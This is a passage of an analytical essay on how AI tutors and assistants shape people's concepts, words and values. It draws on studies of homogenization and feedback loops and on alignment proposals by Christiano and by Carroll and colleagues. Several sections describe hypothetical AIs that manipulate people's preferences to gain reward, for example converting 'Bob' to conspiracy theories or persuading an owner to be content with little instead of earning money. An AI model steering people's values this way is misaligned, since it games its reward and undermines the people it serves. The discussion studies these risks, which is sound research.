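If people can master only some of the domains, they need to choose an order. They do better to start with the domain that has the highest yearly benefit relative to the time it takes to learn, a rule that factories have long used to schedule jobs. That domain may not be the most valuable one. Suppose a treatment for a common disease would take four years to learn about, and each year of delay loses 8 units of benefit. A treatment for a rarer disease would take one year to learn about, and each year of delay loses 3. Starting with the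 common disease loses 8 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 47 units, while starting with the rarer one loses 3 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 43.

The rule needs some adjustment. Domains where the important questions already have answers shouldn't join the queue, since they need good measurement and honest reporting more than new concepts. A domain that makes others easier to learn should move up, as chemistry would for anyone planning to study mirrored animals. Where a mistake would be hard to undo, people should allow more time for checking. This moves the domain down the queue, but people shouldn't put off starting because of it.

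People can speed up some kinds of learning but not others. Tao needed a day to make sense of the Jacobian example, but more than seventy years after the Copenhagen epidemic people still disagree about patients on ventilators. More money or better tutors might have shortened the neurological research, but probably not the disagreement between families, doctors and churches. If a domain is likely to raise this kind of disagreement, people should start discussing it long before any AI is ready to act there, even if the scientific work can wait.

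## How AI help shapes the concepts people adopt

After their courses, the doctors in Leeds and Osaka still disagreed about whether a patient's later approval makes a decision her own, and no test could settle the question. Which view comes to seem obvious to a doctor may depend on how she learned about the machines, and an AI would do much of the teaching in staged learning.

### Birds and aeroplanes

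Mark Wilson's story of the islanders and the aeroplane, from *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), shows how an accident can settle what a word covers. Jackman retells it with an islander called Edwin, whose people call birds "aves". Birds are the only things that fly on the island. Edwin believes that everything that flies is an ave and that every ave is alive. Both beliefs fit everything he has seen, and nothing in the way his people talk makes one more important than the other.

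Suppose Edwin first sees an aeroplane high in the sky. He calls it an ave without hesitating. When it lands and he finds that it isn't alive, he concludes that some aves are not living things. Suppose instead that he first sees an aeroplane parked on the ground. He sees that it isn't alive, so he doesn't call it an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that some things that fly are not aves. In both cases he gives up one old belief and thinks he has only learned a fact about the world. If he first saw the aeroplane in the sky, he would say he had always meant "flying thing" by "ave". If he first saw it on the ground, he would say he had always meant "bird".

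In *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, Edwin finds the aeroplane after a crash and, from a distance, mistakes it for a new house. He then gives up his belief that every house is made of wood and doesn't change how he uses "ave". So the way people first encounter something can even determine which word they extend to cover it.

Jackman explains this by entrenchment. Once Edwin has called the aeroplane an ave, that becomes one of the judgments his other beliefs have to fit, much as an early court ruling limits later ones. Wilson thought something similar happens "in virtually every case" where science enlarges people's view of the world.

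A teacher who understood Edwin could choose his concept for him by choosing where to show him the aeroplane, without saying anything false. The two groups of doctors in Leeds and Osaka might have come to disagree in the same way. Suppose the Leeds course opened with a patient whose machine reminds her to take medicine she used to forget, and who is grateful for it. The doctors decide that her approval makes the decision hers. The Osaka course opened with a patient whose machine prompts her to buy things she never wanted before, and who defends every purchase. Those doctors decide that approval isn't enough. Both courses then cover the same patients, so the two groups end up knowing the same facts. If one AI had taught both groups in the same order, they would have agreed, and the organisers might have thought the doctors had discovered the answer when they had chosen it.

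An AI that chose the order to produce a particular verdict would be steering the doctors. It would influence what they think by choosing what would have that effect, not by helping them understand the subject better. But every course has to start somewhere, so even a tutor with no preference will influence what its students think.

### Which examples people see

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which people read moral dilemmas changed their judgments about them, and that professional philosophers were affected about as much as everyone else. The order also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Something similar happened to Edwin, because in both cases the way the examples happened to be presented influenced the rule people thought they had been following.

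The mix of examples people see also shapes their concepts. In an experiment published in 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6 per cent. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. People's judgments shifted similarly when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to stay consistent prevented it.

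This could cause trouble even when an AI is only trying to help. Suppose it screens out the worst designs for brain machines before any doctor sees them. The doctors would see few harmful designs, so they might start to count mild side effects as harm and reject designs they would once have welcomed. An AI that showed them mostly terrible designs might have the opposite effect. Levari's experiment didn't involve an AI tutor, but a tutor that selects cases for a learner controls how common each kind of case is, which is what Levari varied.

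### Words that spread from chatbots

Chatbots also supply people with vocabulary. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether words that ChatGPT uses unusually often have entered everyday speech. The latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes, up to April 2026. The researchers kept only unscripted conversations, because a writer can paste in an AI's words without adopting them, which people usually can't do when talking.

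Researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose use had followed the same trend before its release. Thirteen to eighteen months after the release, people said "delve" in science and technology podcasts about 44 per cent more often than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common. Words it avoided did not become correspondingly rarer.

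The rise of "delve" didn't last. By the final six months of the data, people on science and technology podcasts used it 15 per cent less than the estimate, and people in a sample of all kinds of podcasts used it 35 per cent less. By then, journalists and social media users had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed popular, perhaps because fewer people had noticed them.

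Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several things in the pictures, the chatbot used one of two words chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". Afterwards the players spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and then described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 players noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

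The experiment shows that people pick up an AI's words without noticing, but not that their concepts change. Someone who switches from "cup" to "mug" has probably not changed her idea of what a mug is. The experiment would have come closer to testing concepts if the players had also sorted a row of vessels, from a teacup to a beer glass, into mugs and other things. Picking up an AI's words would matter more where people have no words of their own. People who tired of "delve" could go back to "explore", but doctors who had learned to call some patients "stable" because an AI or its developers coined the term would have no older word for those patients.

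### Fewer ideas to choose from

Naturalists applied the name "Grant's zebra" the way they did partly because they happened to reach Zimbabwe before the Zambezi. If some had started in each place, they might have noticed earlier that they had a choice about how to use it. So anything that sends everyone to look in the same place makes people more likely to settle on one concept without seeing the others.

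A good deal of evidence suggests that AI help makes people's work more alike, an effect called homogenization. Doshi and Hauser gave some short-story writers either one AI-generated plot idea or up to five. The ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to each other. According to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a measure of this similarity rose by 10.7 per cent with one idea and 8.9 per cent with up to five.

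*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools six comparisons of this sort from four studies. On average, the work people did with AI was 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, and the true average probably lies between 0.40 and 1.33. That is a large effect, but results vary between the studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect of any particular use of AI.

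Part of the cause may be that the AI's own ideas are so similar to one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The AI's ideas were less varied in all five, by amounts ranging from small to enormous. How people use the help also matters. In an experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who stuck closely to an AI's draft wrote less diverse stories than people who didn't.

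The same research on AI personas draws on a distinction between three parts of diversity: how many kinds of thing there are, how evenly they are represented, and how far apart they are. For staged learning, the distance between ideas is probably the most important. A hundred doctors who each defend a slightly different version of the approval view have more opinions than two doctors who disagree about whether approval matters at all, but they are much less likely to discover that they have a choice to make.

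Something similar may be happening in science. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed about 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who didn't and received far more citations, but the range of topics in research that used AI was nearly 5 per cent narrower. This fits Messeri and Crockett's worry that scientists will explore mainly the questions AI tools are good at answering. It isn't proof, because the scientists chose whether to use AI, and a field that already has plenty of data may attract both AI and many researchers. Also, most of the AI in these papers was software for analysing data, not chatbots that suggested ideas.

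The best evidence on the other side comes from Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to rate each one. After AlphaGo began to beat the best human players in 2016, professionals made better decisions. They also played new moves more often, and those moves tended to be good. Players had inherited opinions over centuries about which openings were sound, and they learned from the programs that some of those opinions were wrong.

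This is encouraging, but players can make moves that nobody made before without becoming more different from each other. If every professional copies the same surprising opening from the same program, their play may become less varied. Go players can also test a new idea by playing it, but a doctor with an unusual idea of what makes a decision the patient's own can't test it that way, so she has less evidence to weigh against the view her AI tutor seems to favour.

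### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI can also change what people think by arguing for a view, or just by finishing their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Participants who used it tended to favour the same side in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and in a survey afterwards their own views had shifted the same way.

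Later experiments had similar results. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two, with 2,582 people in total, in which an AI assistant offered slanted suggestions for completing a sentence. In a survey afterwards, people's attitudes had moved towards the views in those suggestions. The topics included the death penalty, standardized tests in schools and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, told the magazine that few people realise chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way.

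*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how AI help shapes a writer's ideas. A person writing alone searches her memory for something to say, while a person writing with an assistant reads its suggestions and decides whether to keep them or build on them. She may reject many of them and feel in charge throughout, but she is still choosing from the assistant's list. If she had thought for another minute, she might have had an idea that wasn't on it.

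These experiments measured opinions, and an opinion can change while the concepts behind it stay the same. Someone who turns against the death penalty after using an assistant still means the same thing by "death penalty". The social media question is less clear, because people could change their minds about what social media does or about what counts as "good for society". The survey didn't separate the two.

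To find out whether an AI had changed people's concept of something, researchers would have to test where people draw the concept's boundary. An AI tutor could teach two groups the same facts about invented brain machines, but in opposite orders, as in Leeds and Osaka. Both groups would then answer questions about the facts and judge patients who fall between the clear cases. If they agreed about the facts but not about the patients, the order of the lessons would have changed what they meant by a decision. The experiment would be fairly cheap, but until somebody runs it, the case that AI can shape concepts rests mainly on stories like Edwin's, on experiments without AI, and on evidence that AI influences words and opinions, which may well change concepts too.

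### When AI learns from people it has taught

People also influence AI, because developers train new models on what people write and which answers they prefer. If earlier models have already influenced those people, that influence indirectly reaches the new model. Researchers worry that models trained largely on AI text will lose variety, a problem they call model collapse. Some have hoped that fresh human language would prevent it, but Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent source, since people now use chatbots' words even when speaking without a chatbot.

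They also point out that the influence is lopsided, because many people talk to a few AI systems. In a simple simulation, people in a network copied words from their neighbours, and one member had a fixed preference. When that member had many connections, its word spread much further than when it was an ordinary speaker, and reached people who had never dealt with it directly. A doctor who avoids AI could still pick up its terms from colleagues.

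Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could trap a whole population in a false belief. In their model, a group of people and one AI estimate the same unknown quantity. At each step, everyone takes a new measurement with some random error. The AI combines the people's current beliefs and announces the result, which each person adds to her own evidence as if it were independent. But the result already includes her earlier opinion, so she counts her own evidence twice. At the next step, the AI collects these overconfident opinions and passes them on to everybody.

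Whether this does lasting damage depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. Let N − 1 be the number of people. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. In one trip from the people to the AI and back, their combined confidence is multiplied by

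(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is more than 1, old confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a steady trickle. The errors in the first few measurements come to outweigh everything learned later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never settles on the truth. With 100 people, fairly modest trust is enough:

| Weight on each side | Confidence multiplied per round trip | Result |
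|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | the group approaches the truth |
| 0.1 | 1 | it still approaches the truth, but with too much confidence |
| 0.2 | 4 | it becomes certain of something false |

After ten round trips, a factor of 4 multiplies the original confidence by about a million.

The low threshold for an AI with a billion users is somewhat less alarming than it looks, because the product grows with the number of people only if the AI adds up their confidence as though each person were a separate witness. If it averages their confidence instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is just λ₂, so the group gets stuck only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each voice less weight in a larger group, that people check facts, and that an AI can learn some things without relying on human opinion. Nobody knows how strong these corrections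 are compared with the feedback loop.

Another test of the loop used language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people who held opinions taken from an online debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority" that they believed was an expert. It was actually another copy of the model, and its only information was the group's current opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. The adviser produced this agreement without any information of its own, though real people might be more stubborn or have better reasons to disagree.

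Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real life using WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. They had a language model list the concepts, meaning the subjects that came up, in these conversations. They then arranged about 5.4 million of these concepts in a tree, with broad subjects near the root and specific ones at the tips. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of subjects most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

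They measured diversity by taking pairs of subjects that users had mentioned and finding the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. If T is the number of subjects in the whole tree and A is the average number of times the tree is larger than this branch, the diversity score is

(log T − log A) / log T.

In a tree of a million subjects where every pair meets in a branch of a thousand, A is 1,000 and the score is (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the subjects are unrelated, and 0 means they are all the same.

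During the period the data covered, the site replaced one version of a GPT model with the next three times. Each time, the diversity of what users wrote about moral, political and religious subjects turned downward. Since most other influences change gradually, a sudden change in trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new model caused it. The evidence was weaker when Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually. All six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

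Over the whole period, the diversity of these value-laden subjects fell among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have found more uses for the models. They describe the evidence as early and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

There is a simpler explanation for the drops in diversity than a feedback loop. A new version may answer differently, and people may then ask different things, even if its training data contained nothing that earlier models had influenced. The drops are therefore better evidence that a model affects what people write about than that people's altered views feed back into the model through its training data. A fall in the diversity of subjects also doesn't show whether people's concepts have grown more alike, because two users can mention the same subjects while disagreeing about what "harm"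 or "freedom" covers.

For staged learning, the loop could be worse than the model suggests, because in the model there is a true value to find. If a population becomes certain of a wrong number, a careful outsider with good instruments can show that it is wrong. But AI tutors and doctors might convince each other that approval makes a decision the patient's own. If the meaning of "the patient's own" had left that question open, no instrument could show them to be mistaken, and they might never learn that another group could reasonably have reached the opposite view.

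### Help that outruns moral judgment

None of these effects requires an AI with bad intentions. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have discussed an argument that even an AI that sincerely tries to do what people want could corrupt their values. The argument is based on a familiar weakness of machine learning. A network that recognises photographs almost perfectly can fail badly on pictures unlike those in its training data, and people can find tiny changes to an image that make the network give absurd answers. Evolution and upbringing have likewise trained human moral judgment on a narrow range of situations. Outside that range, people's judgments may be close to random, though people might feel quite sure of them.

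A helpful AI could take people out of that range by giving them new powers faster than their moral ideas can adjust, or by offering pleasures far harder to resist than any existing game or drug. If someone asks for the best argument on a moral question, it might find one that is wrong but almost irresistible. And when it searches a huge number of possibilities for what people would like most, some of the ones they rate highest may score well only because human judgment fails there. Christiano and colleagues' vault has the same weakness, except that what fails there is the camera rather than a person's values.

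Other AIs may try to change people's values on purpose, and they would have an advantage over AIs that defend against them. An attacking AI can easily check whether it has persuaded someone, so it can learn from its failures. A defending AI has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. A person could refuse all outside messages, but then she would also miss arguments that might improve her views. That would be a serious loss for someone who is still unsure what she values, but a minor one for someone who is already sure and wants no further moral growth.

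The main reply is that people can reason as well as react. Snap judgments may be useless in a strange situation, but someone who thinks carefully can often notice the strangeness and slow down. Explicit reasoning has also worked in fields that evolution never prepared people for, such as quantum physics. An image classifier, by contrast, can fail on pictures that look to a person just like its training images.

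This reply is fairly strong, and staged learning depends on it, because the scheme assumes that people can reach sound judgments in an unfamiliar domain by studying it. But careful reasoning can go wrong for a long time before anybody corrects it. Physics has experiments to expose mistakes, but intelligent people have reasoned their way into cults and murderous political movements. The philosophers who changed their principles depending on the order of the dilemmas were reasoning explicitly, and they were experts at it.

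Some people would trust gut feeling instead. If a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, the horror most people feel is a better guide than the theory. But instinct may be no help in a really new case. Suppose someone discovers that creatures that seem to be conscious have evolved inside a computer game she is running, and she has to decide whether she may switch it off. Leaving it on isn't automatically the safe choice, because running it for ever might use resources that could do more good elsewhere. A sensible approach is to use instinct and reasoning to check each other, and to treat a conflict between them as a warning. This works less well if an AI's argument appeals to both, or if wishful thinking has already made them agree.

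Another response is that an AI clever enough to cause this problem should also be able to avoid it, if it shares people's wish not to have their values corrupted. This may be true of an AI whose owner worries about this corruption, but many owners won't, and their AIs may be no more concerned than they are.

An AI will meet choices that human values, as they stand, don't settle. Even one that cares a great deal may not know how to ask people about these choices without influencing their answers. If it is very cautious, it will do nothing or settle for poor options that seem safe. If it isn't cautious enough, it may change people's values while trying to find out what they are.

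Staged learning reduces part of this danger, because it keeps AI from rushing people into situations they haven't thought about. But the same dilemma arises when AI teaches people about those situations. Suppose an AI is trying to find out whether a patient would accept a machine that starts to carry out her decisions slightly before she is aware of making them. It could tell her that the machine acts on her wishes faster than she can, or that it acts before she has agreed to anything. Both descriptions are true, and she might well say yes to the first and no to the second. The AI could give her both, but it would still have to choose which to give first.

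## Leaving decisions to better-informed successors without being steered

Someone who doesn't trust her own verdict on a brain machine could leave the decision to a person who knows more, such as herself after a year of study. But whoever teaches her during that year can influence what she decides. In appendices to their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues describe how people might pass decisions to wiser successors and stop anyone else from choosing what those successors will think.

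### Judging one day at a time

An AI may have to choose between plans whose most important effects lie centuries ahead. People today can't judge those effects, partly because they may lack the concepts. For example, a plan might decide the fate of an alien form of life, and nobody yet knows what would make such life matter morally. But a person can judge what happens to her over the next day. Narrow elicitation is enough to determine whether she will have eaten, slept and stayed out of danger.

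Christiano and colleagues turn these small judgments into a goal for the AI:

1. The AI considers many possible futures. Each contains people to whom she could hand the decision, usually versions of herself one day older.
2. She compares these people by asking what has happened to them. If one missed a meal and another had dinner, she will probably prefer the one who had dinner.
3. The successor she picks chooses another successor in the same way. The first successor doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict her choice.
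4. After a great many steps, the AI takes the action that it expects the last successor to like best.

The last successor may have had many years to learn, so she can have opinions about things the first person couldn't understand. She may be a different person, because anyone in the chain can choose someone wiser than herself, or eventually a machine.

The AI couldn't predict the last successor's opinions in any detail, but according to the paper, it wouldn't have to. It can expect her to want people alive and to want the means to carry out whatever she decides. So it can protect people, gather resources and wait for instructions.

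The scheme needs an AI that can keep people safe and people who are content to let it wait. The AI must also be able to reason about what people want and what they would say, at least at the level of the report. The people in the chain must be basically reasonable and able to reason at that level too. This last assumption is demanding, since few people would find the report easy to follow.

Even sensible people make small mistakes, and over a long chain of successors one becomes likely to last. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that someone picks a successor with a flaw that nobody later corrects. Over thirty years, or about 10,957 daily choices, the chance of avoiding every such mistake is 0.9999^10,957, or about one in three.

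The reply that people run the same risk without AI is fair when the mistakes are accidental. But an AI that searches through possible futures may find ones in which a mistake benefits somebody. Most successors in the chain also exist only in the AI's predictions, so they can't object if it predicts them wrongly.

### The version from 2012

Christiano (2012), one of the coauthors, had proposed something more abstract nine years earlier. *A formalization of indirect normativity* made precise what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, the idea of giving an AI a way to find out what is good instead of a list of good things. *Indirect decision theory* describes a world's value under this approach as how good a person would judge it to be after idealized reflection.

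The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains the 2012 version. Developers make a mathematical model of one human brain and describe an environment in which it spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is to maximize whatever measure of value the brain arrives at. The goal is well defined even if nobody runs the model, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is well defined even if nobody counts them. The AI would act on its best estimate of that measure. Christiano didn't think this solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

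The same post objects that the model's designers would make moral choices without admitting it. A hungry person is less generous, so the designers might leave hunger out. But someone who has never been hungry may care less about people who are. The designers would also have to choose whose brain to model, at what age and for how long, and any of these choices could change the result after centuries of thought.

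*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that such schemes leave the hard work to imaginary people. It favors finding out how people actually make decisions, improving that process by their own standards, and building the result into an AI. A reply in the discussion argues that since people can guess what they will think tomorrow, a powerful AI should be able to roughly estimate what simulated researchers would conclude.

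The 2021 version avoids some of these difficulties. Its people live ordinary lives in the real world, so nobody has to decide whether to simulate hunger. Christiano has said he also doubted whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about the earlier version's abstract definition, and thought that people in the strange situation it described might reach bad conclusions. The newer version relies on predictions about people much like those alive today, which should be easier for a powerful AI to make.

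Staged learning goes further in the same direction, because the AI waits for real people to learn and then listens to them. This removes the risk of predicting their views wrongly, but it takes much longer.

### An advertisement for paperclips

Honest answers don't protect the chain of successors from being steered. Through narrow elicitation, a person can learn whether events happened for the ordinary reasons she has in mind, but not whether something outside her understanding was a harmless accident or part of somebody's plan, since a reporter may describe both as chance.

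Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. He shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. When she looks back, she can't find anything wrong with how she reached this view. If she is a successor in the chain, the AI will treat her enthusiasm as the opinion of someone who has had five more years to think.

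The defence is to ask what she would have thought if she had seen a different advertisement. Before she sees one, she has no reason to prefer any advertisement to another, so all the versions of her that could result look equally good as successors. Nearly all of them would dislike a world full of paperclips. The AI should therefore average their opinions rather than rely on the one version who happens to exist.

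Suppose there are 1,000 versions. Of these, 999 rate the paperclip world at 0.1, and the one who saw the marketer's advertisement rates it at 1.0. The average is

(999 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 0.1009.

If the 999 rate an ordinary world at 0.6 and the convert rates it at 0, its average rating is 0.5994. The AI chooses the ordinary world, even though nobody has discovered how the advertisement worked or that it was a trick.

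To do this with a real marketer, the AI has to consider what else he might have done. It may not be able to follow his reasoning and may know only that somebody is trying to promote paperclips. The paper expresses hope that the AI can still roughly estimate how people would have turned out otherwise, but says it is fairly plausible that this kind of reasoning will remain an open problem.

The possible worlds also have to differ in the influence being tested. If the marketer had made 900 of the 1,000 advertisements, the average would be 0.91. An AI tutor that teaches everyone the same course would have a similar advantage. Comparing a doctor who had toast before her lesson with one who had porridge wouldn't show the tutor's influence, because both heard the same lesson.

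### When the rare successor is right

Averaging can also let many uninformed opinions outweigh an informed one. Suppose the dog's owner reads one of a thousand library books the night before the operation, and only one explains chirality. The 999 possible versions of him who read a different book rate the mirror-image plan at 0.9, while the one who read about chirality rates it at 0. The average is 0.8991, so the AI goes ahead with the plan and the dog starves.

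In this calculation, the man who has learned something important looks the same as the woman who fell for an advertisement, because each disagrees with 999 others after an experience that the others didn't have. The owner didn't know that chemistry mattered. If he had, he could have avoided the problem by saying in advance that he trusts versions of himself who have studied chemistry more than versions who have read a thriller. The versions would then no longer have looked equally good, so the AI wouldn't have needed to average over all of them.

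Another possible test is to let the versions exchange reasons. The man who read about chirality could explain it to the others, and they could ask a laboratory whether mirror-image enzymes digest ordinary dog food. Most of them would then change their minds because of a fact they could check. The paperclip enthusiast could only show the others her advertisement. This test would separate many real lessons from tricks, but it would help less with questions no laboratory can answer, such as whether later approval makes a decision the patient's own.

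The majority can go wrong even without a marketer. In another of the report's examples, people are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. If the air changes slightly, they feel fine at first but very slowly lose their judgment. Nearly all the atmospheres an AI could consider would have this effect. Suppose people in 950 out of 1,000 atmospheres end up rating a terrible plan at 1.0, while those in the other 50 rate it at 0.1. The average is 0.955, so the AI mistakes the loss of judgment for the correct result of careful thinking.

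Christiano and colleagues would keep the average as a starting point and let arguments override it. One argument is that people tend to reason best in conditions like those they are adapted to, so the 50 deserve more trust. The AI wouldn't need to know why the other atmospheres cause harm. It could shield people from some changes, or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. Christiano and colleagues warn against simply trusting whatever would happen if nobody intervened, because a manipulator might already have arranged that.

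They consider this problem easier than manipulation because nobody is trying to defeat the AI's precautions. But their remedy needs care in a scheme meant to teach people unfamiliar things. A rule that always favoured people who think like their ancestors would favour those who still believed that miasma causes disease. It seems better to keep the conditions of learning familiar, with enough sleep, plenty of time and colleagues free to disagree, while letting people's beliefs change as much as the evidence requires.

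### Why people shouldn't judge their own world

An AI might also steer people so that its own work looks better. Suppose its job is to earn money for its owner in a competitive economy. It may find it easier to persuade her to be happy with very little. If it scores each possible future by how satisfied she would be, it will persuade her instead of earning the money.

The report's remedy is to have someone from a different possible future do the judging. Suppose plan A leaves the owner poor but makes her rate everything 10 out of 10. Plan B makes her comfortable and doesn't change her judgment, so under plan B she would rate her own life 7 and her life under plan A 2.

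| | Rating by the version who lives in it | Rating by the version from the other plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: poor but manipulated | 10 | 2 |
| Plan B: comfortable | 7 | 10 |

Plan A wins if each version rates her own life, but loses if each rates the other's. The manipulated version is so easy to please that she gives plan B full marks, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating her. The judge doesn't have to visit the other future, because she can ask the AI what it predicts will happen there, just as the vault's owner asks about the diamond.

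The judge's preferences may differ from those of the people she is judging. A merchant might give a monk's life a low mark even though the monk chose it freely and with good reason. The judges may also guess which future is their own and favour it because they want to exist, a risk that Christiano acknowledges.

A regulator could apply the same principle to brain machines. If everyone on the review panel has one, the machines may have influenced the verdict. But people who live with the machines know things about them that nobody else does. It would be sensible to hear their evidence and give the final decision to a panel of people without machines.

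### Goals that an AI can influence

Research on training AI from human feedback runs into the same difficulty. Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) allow preferences to change, including in response to the AI's actions. They write a person's state of mind as θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action is R_θ, so the same action can earn different rewards from the same person at different times.

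In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob doesn't want the AI to show him any, even if he later comes to believe them. But if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he will want to see them all the time. The AI gets a reward of −100 for the first exposure and 100 for each later one, because Bob has changed. After three exposures the total is 100, so an AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him.

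No way of treating Bob is best by the standards of both his states of mind, and the numbers don't show which state to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. If Bob were a boy who hated his first piano lesson and loved all the later ones, many people would be glad someone had made him start.

Making the AI plan less far ahead isn't a reliable solution. An AI that plans only one step ahead wouldn't try to convert Bob, because the reward for converting him comes only later. But the same AI would fill a news page with clickbait, which people click on immediately and resent afterwards. An AI that planned further ahead would predict the loss of its readers' trust.

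Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment an AI should try to satisfy:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The AI may manipulate her freely, because her earlier objections don't count |
| The person's at the start | Her first opinions may become permanent, or she may become miserable pursuing them |
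| That of the selves she would have been without the AI | The AI can't help her do better than that, and may still push her in a bad direction |
| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Some manipulation pays at once, and the AI can do less |
| That of one self chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and satisfying it may still turn her into someone else |
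| That of every self she could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as having no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The third answer can fail when an AI changes what someone wants without trying to. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An AI that serves his first opinion will encourage him to write and keep encouraging him when he is unhappy. What he wants then changes because the AI gave him what he asked for.

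The chain of successors is closest to the seventh answer, with the last successor as the correct self. Averaging and outside judges are ways to make that choice less arbitrary and harder to exploit. Carroll and colleagues found a flaw in every rule they tried, which suggests that no simple formula will let an AI determine which influence is acceptable. Their very simple cases show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people usually help each other acceptably without a complete theory of how to do it.

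They also see that avoiding all influence would be a mistake. A tutor that left its students exactly as they would have been without it would be useless. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore suggests a limit on influence. It compares the preferences a person would be expected to have with the AI and under some baseline, and calls the distance between them at each step the divergence. If D₁ is the divergence at the first step, D₂ at the second and so on, their total must stay within a budget:

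D₁ + D₂ + … + D_H ≤ B.

A second limit applies to how far preferences may shift in a single step.

Suppose an AI tutor asks a doctor each week how much a patient's later approval should matter, on a scale from 0 to 100. With an ordinary course, she would be expected to answer 50, 52 and 54. With the AI tutor, she answers 51, 55 and 60. These answers differ from the expected ones by 1, 3 and 6, for a total of 10, so a tutor with a budget of 8 has exceeded it.

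A budget like this could limit the damage when nobody can tell whether an influence is good. But it also limits good teaching, since anyone who learns that germs cause influenza will change many opinions quickly. And a tiny shift can matter a great deal if it leads a doctor to approve a machine she would otherwise have narrowly rejected. The budget would probably work better as a prompt to investigate than as a strict rule.

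*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies values that change across a population, between generations or after a sudden event. It warns that an assistant that aims at what a user seems to want now may fail to adapt when she or her society changes. People who teach a new domain need to watch for this too, because a tutor could keep giving doctors the explanations they liked in the first week long after they need harder ones.

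### Safeguards for a real course

The organisers of a course on brain machines can teach groups of doctors in different ways, though they can't see how each doctor would have turned out under a thousand different versions of the course. They could randomly assign doctors to AI tutors that different companies had built from different data, and vary which cases come first. Some groups should learn from people without any AI.

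Suppose there are six groups of 100 doctors. Three groups first meet the grateful patient from the Leeds course, and the other three first meet the shopping patient from the Osaka course. After the course, the organisers ask the doctors whether a patient's later approval makes a decision her own. The table gives the share who answer "yes".

| Taught by | Grateful patient first | Shopping patient first |
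|---|---|---|
| First AI tutor | 70% | 68% |
| Second AI tutor | 66% | 37% |
| People, without AI | 64% | 35% |

For students taught by the second tutor or by the human teachers, the order of the cases changes the result by 29 percentage points, far more than chance would explain in groups of this size. This suggests that those courses didn't settle the question. The first tutor's students mostly answer "yes" whichever patient they meet first.

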